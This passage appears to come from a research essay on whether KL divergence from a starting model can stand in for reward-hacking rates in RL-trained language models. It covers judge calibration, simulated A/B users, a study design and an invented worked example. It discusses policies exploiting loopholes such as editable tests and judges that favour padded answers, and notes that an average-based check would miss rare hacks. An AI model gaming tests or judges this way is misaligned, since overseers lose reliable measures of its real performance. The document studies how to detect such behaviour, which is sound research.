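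| | Raw judge scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies ranked correctly | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Typical error, on a 0-to-1 scale | 0.083 | 0.026 |
| 95% intervals that contain the true value | 0% | about 95% |

The method ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly with trusted labels on only 5% of the prompts. Raw scores already ranked the policies fairly well, so the method mainly improved estimates of how good each policy was.

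The check uses 50 to 200 trusted labels to compare a new policy's average trusted score with the average the curve predicts. Three of the four new policies passed. The unhelpful policy failed because the curve overestimated its quality by 0.31, so the method reported no value for it. That policy still ranked last, which was correct.

The experiment is limited evidence about hacking because the trusted scores came from another language model, none of the policies had been trained against the judge, and five policies are too few to estimate a trial-level R². The check also uses only an average. If 2% of a policy's responses were hacks that the judge overrated by 0.8 each, the average would be off by 0.016. With 200 labels and ordinary errors of about 0.2 per response, that is roughly one standard error, so the check would usually miss the hacks.

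Landesberg and Narayan also tried to judge new policies from the first policy's logged responses, using the same kind of weights as in the Wordle experiment. The copy with a different seed should have had an effective sample size of 100%, but it had 26%, which suggests that the recorded log-probabilities were unreliable. KL estimates rely on the same log-probabilities, so a validation study should first check that the measured KL between a model and an identical copy is zero.

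### Simulated users and new treatments

In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) ask when language models can replace people in A/B tests. Their method also calibrates simulated responses against real ones, under two assumptions. The first is Prentice's fourth condition, that the treatment carries no further information about the real response once the simulated response and the user's characteristics are known. The second is that the relationship between simulated and real responses is the same in the new experiment as in the calibration data.

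They tested it on 417 Upworthy experiments that compared a headline phrased as a question with one that wasn't. Questions lowered the real click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini predicted a fall of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. The two most flexible calibrations raised this to 0.072 and 0.079 points. These are still only 62% and 68% of the real effect, but Persson and colleagues describe the gap as closed because the remaining difference was within sampling error.

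Their central argument is that nobody can verify the method for a truly novel treatment, which is where it would save the most. A team can test the assumptions on past experiments, and a failure would refute them. Passing proves much less, because a new treatment may affect people in a way that the simulated users don't reproduce and that no past treatment involved. Only real responses to the new treatment can reveal this.

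Their simulation is less convincing than their argument. The calibrated estimate was off by 0.14 for a new treatment with an effect of 0.72, but it was also off by 0.12 for an old treatment with an effect of 0.30, which is a larger relative error. The argument doesn't depend on the simulation, though, and it applies directly to KL and new kinds of hack.

### What has been done for KL

The closest existing work uses KL to predict forgetting, the loss of a model's earlier skills. *RL's Razor* (2025), the source of the R² of 0.96 that Lambert reports, compared models trained with different objectives and settings and called KL on the new task a reliable predictor of forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) pooled several models, training methods and datasets and found a much weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 (an R² of 0.27). A larger KL did not always go with more forgetting.

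Some of that difference could be noise, since *Retaining by Doing* estimated KL from only 100 examples. A relationship found in one setting may also weaken across settings. Either way, forgetting is probably easier to predict from distance than hacking, because almost any large change to a model can damage its old skills.

The 325 runs by Deng and colleagues are the closest to a suitable collection for hacking. Of their 33 recipes, 31 share the same loophole, so the training changes are comparable, but the collection does not include KL values.

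### A design for the missing study

The study needs a baseline recipe and a list of changes to it. For each change, the researchers train several runs with the change and several without, using different random seeds. All runs share the starting model, the tasks and the number of steps. At the end of each run, the researchers estimate reverse KL per response from the starting model. Auditors then check a random sample of responses for reward hacking, without knowing which recipe produced them. The difference between the two groups of runs gives the change's effect on KL and the hack rate.

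The standard errors must reflect variation between runs as well as between responses. A hack rate of 15% estimated from 500 responses has a sampling error of 1.6 percentage points (one standard error), but two runs of the same training recipe may differ by much more than that.

Three further details could mislead the researchers:

- A run that happens to hack more may also happen to move further, so the errors in the two effects are correlated. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, an error correlation of 0.5 raised the estimated R² from 0.60 to 0.98. The researchers could measure KL on one set of runs and hacking on another, or estimate the covariance of the errors from repeated runs and subtract it.
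- Engineers often stop runs when KL spikes, so a collection of finished runs leaves out some of the most informative ones. Screening of this kind can make a surrogate look better than it is. It narrows the spread of effects, and the noise correction may then subtract more variance than the data contain. Schultzberg gives a case where the corrected R² comes out at 1 when the truth is 0.6.
- A change that merely slows learning lowers both KL and hacking. The researchers should also record how many tasks each policy truly solves, or KL might get credit for identifying runs that learned nothing.

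### A worked example

In this invented example, the baseline recipe hacks 15% of the time, and researchers measure how eight training changes affect KL and the hack rate. Each effect has a standard error of 2 nats for KL and 2 percentage points for the hack rate.

| Training change | Effect on KL (nats) | Effect on hack rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | −6 | −6 |
| Fewer responses per prompt | −4 | −9 |
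| Easy problems first | −2 | +6 |
| New random prompt order | 0 | −1 |
| Larger batches | +2 | +1 |
| More responses per prompt | +4 | +12 |
| Looser clipping of updates | +6 | +1 |
| Higher learning rate | +8 | +4 |

The average effect is 1 nat on KL and 1 point on the hack rate. The observed variances are 24 and 44, and the covariance is 20, which gives an R² of 20²/(24 × 44) = 0.38. Subtracting the squared standard error of 4 leaves variances of 20 and 40, so the corrected value is

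R²_trial = 20² / (20 × 40) = 0.5.

If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would account for 2 of the 20 units of covariance, and R² would fall to 0.41.

Now suppose an engineer measures a new change's effect on KL as x nats, with the same precision. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the predicted effect on the hack rate is

1 + (20/24) · (x − 1) points,

with a standard deviation of √(40 − 20²/24) = 4.8 points. To accept the change without an audit, the engineer wants at most a 10% chance that it raises the hack rate. The predicted effect must then be at least 1.28 standard deviations below zero, or −6.2 points, and this requires x to be −7.6 nats or lower. That is the surrogate threshold effect for accepting a change. For rejecting one with the same confidence, the threshold is +7.2 nats.

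None of the eight changes lowers KL by the 7.6 nats needed to accept it without an audit, and only the higher learning rate raises KL by the 7.2 nats needed to reject it. Among similar future changes, the engineer could accept about 4% and reject about 10% from KL alone, and would have to audit the other 86%. Measuring KL perfectly would only move the thresholds to −5.7 and +5.7 nats, because most of the uncertainty comes from the loose relationship between a change's effect on KL and its effect on reward hacking.

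An R² of 0.5 would make KL a real but weak guide to choosing recipes. An engineer who always chose the recipe with the lower KL would also put easy problems first, which raises the hack rate by 6 points in this example.

### How many runs the study needs

Eight training changes are far too few to validate KL divergence as a surrogate for reward hacking. Even before correcting for noise, the 95% interval for the correlation between the changes' effects on KL and their effects on reward hacking runs from about −0.16 to 0.92, so KL could be a useless surrogate or an excellent one.

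Schultzberg's simulations give a rough idea of how many changes are needed to estimate the rule. The allowed share of bad releases was 5%, and the true R² was 0.6. The estimated rule broke the 5% limit in 20% of collections with 100 changes, 13% with 200, and 6% with 400.

Each change also needs several runs. If single runs of one recipe vary with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, estimating the change's effect with a standard error of 2 points takes ten runs with the change and ten without. This much variation is plausible. Deng and colleagues ranked eight recipes by when hacking began, using five real runs per recipe, and that ranking had a correlation of only 0.67 with one from five other runs per recipe.

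Their 325 runs took about 9,000 GPU hours, or 28 GPU hours each, with models of 4 billion parameters or fewer. At that rate, 100 changes with 20 runs each would take about 55,000 GPU hours. Comparing every change with one shared set of baseline runs would almost halve that total. An error in the shared runs would shift all the effects equally, so the researchers would have to leave that error out of the noise correction.

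A larger budget is sometimes better used for more runs per change than for more changes. With 200 changes and a true R² of 0.5, the typical error in the estimated R² was 0.28 when the noise variance was twice the true variance, 0.17 when they were equal, and 0.11 when the noise variance was half the true variance. Doubling the runs per change halves the noise variance, which cut the error by almost 40%, while doubling the number of changes should cut it by about 30%. When noise is already low, as in the worked example, adding changes probably helps more.

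Researchers could use the same runs to test other indicators with little extra effort. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) extends the many-trial method from a single surrogate to an index that combines several. Researchers could test whether adding KL improves an index that includes, for example, response length and the gap between two judges.

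### Which changes belong together

A high R² can come entirely from mixing different kinds of change. One of Schultzberg's constructions has two equally common classes of change. Within each class, the effects on the proxy and the outcome are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. Both effects average −3 in the first class and 3 in the second. Pooling the classes adds 9 to both variances and to the covariance, so R² becomes 9²/(10 × 10) = 0.81. The first class might contain ways of training less and the second ways of training more. KL would distinguish the two classes, but it wouldn't help an engineer choose between changes in the same class.

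Changes to the KL penalty should be analyzed separately from other training changes because they act directly on the surrogate, KL. In the pass-or-fail calculation for the prime-number prompt, weakening the penalty raised both KL and the hack rate because more responses passed, but the hack share stayed the same. Li and colleagues show that the share stays the same throughout training, not only at the final optimum, if each update multiplies every response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. A study of penalty changes could therefore find that KL is an excellent proxy for the hack rate but useless for the hack share.

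Repairs to the tests are a third class of training change. They can remove most hacks while hardly affecting KL, so a single R² computed across repairs and penalty changes would describe neither class.

Researchers should fix the classes before they see the results, or they could keep regrouping the changes until KL looked good. Even then, a class may contain different kinds of changes. When one change in five came from a hidden group with a weaker relationship between proxy and outcome, Schultzberg's method estimated the overall R² almost correctly, but 26% of the changes it released were bad, against a limit of 10%.

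### Whether the result would carry over to a new hack

The rule assumes that the next training change comes from the same population as the earlier ones, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the paper. A new kind of hack could easily violate this assumption. A hack that already appears fairly often in the reference policy's outputs can become common with less KL divergence than a rare one, so a threshold fitted to rare hacks could miss it.

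Researchers can test part of this by including several loopholes, such as editable tests, visible examples and a judge that gives padded answers higher scores. They would fit the relationship on all but one loophole and use it to predict the effects for the one left out. If the predictions are good, they should match the measured effects on average, and a regression of measured on predicted effects should have a slope near 1. Repeating this for each loophole would show how much the relationship varies between hacks. However, a study with 200 training changes and six loopholes would contain only six tests of transfer, all on loopholes its designers already knew about.
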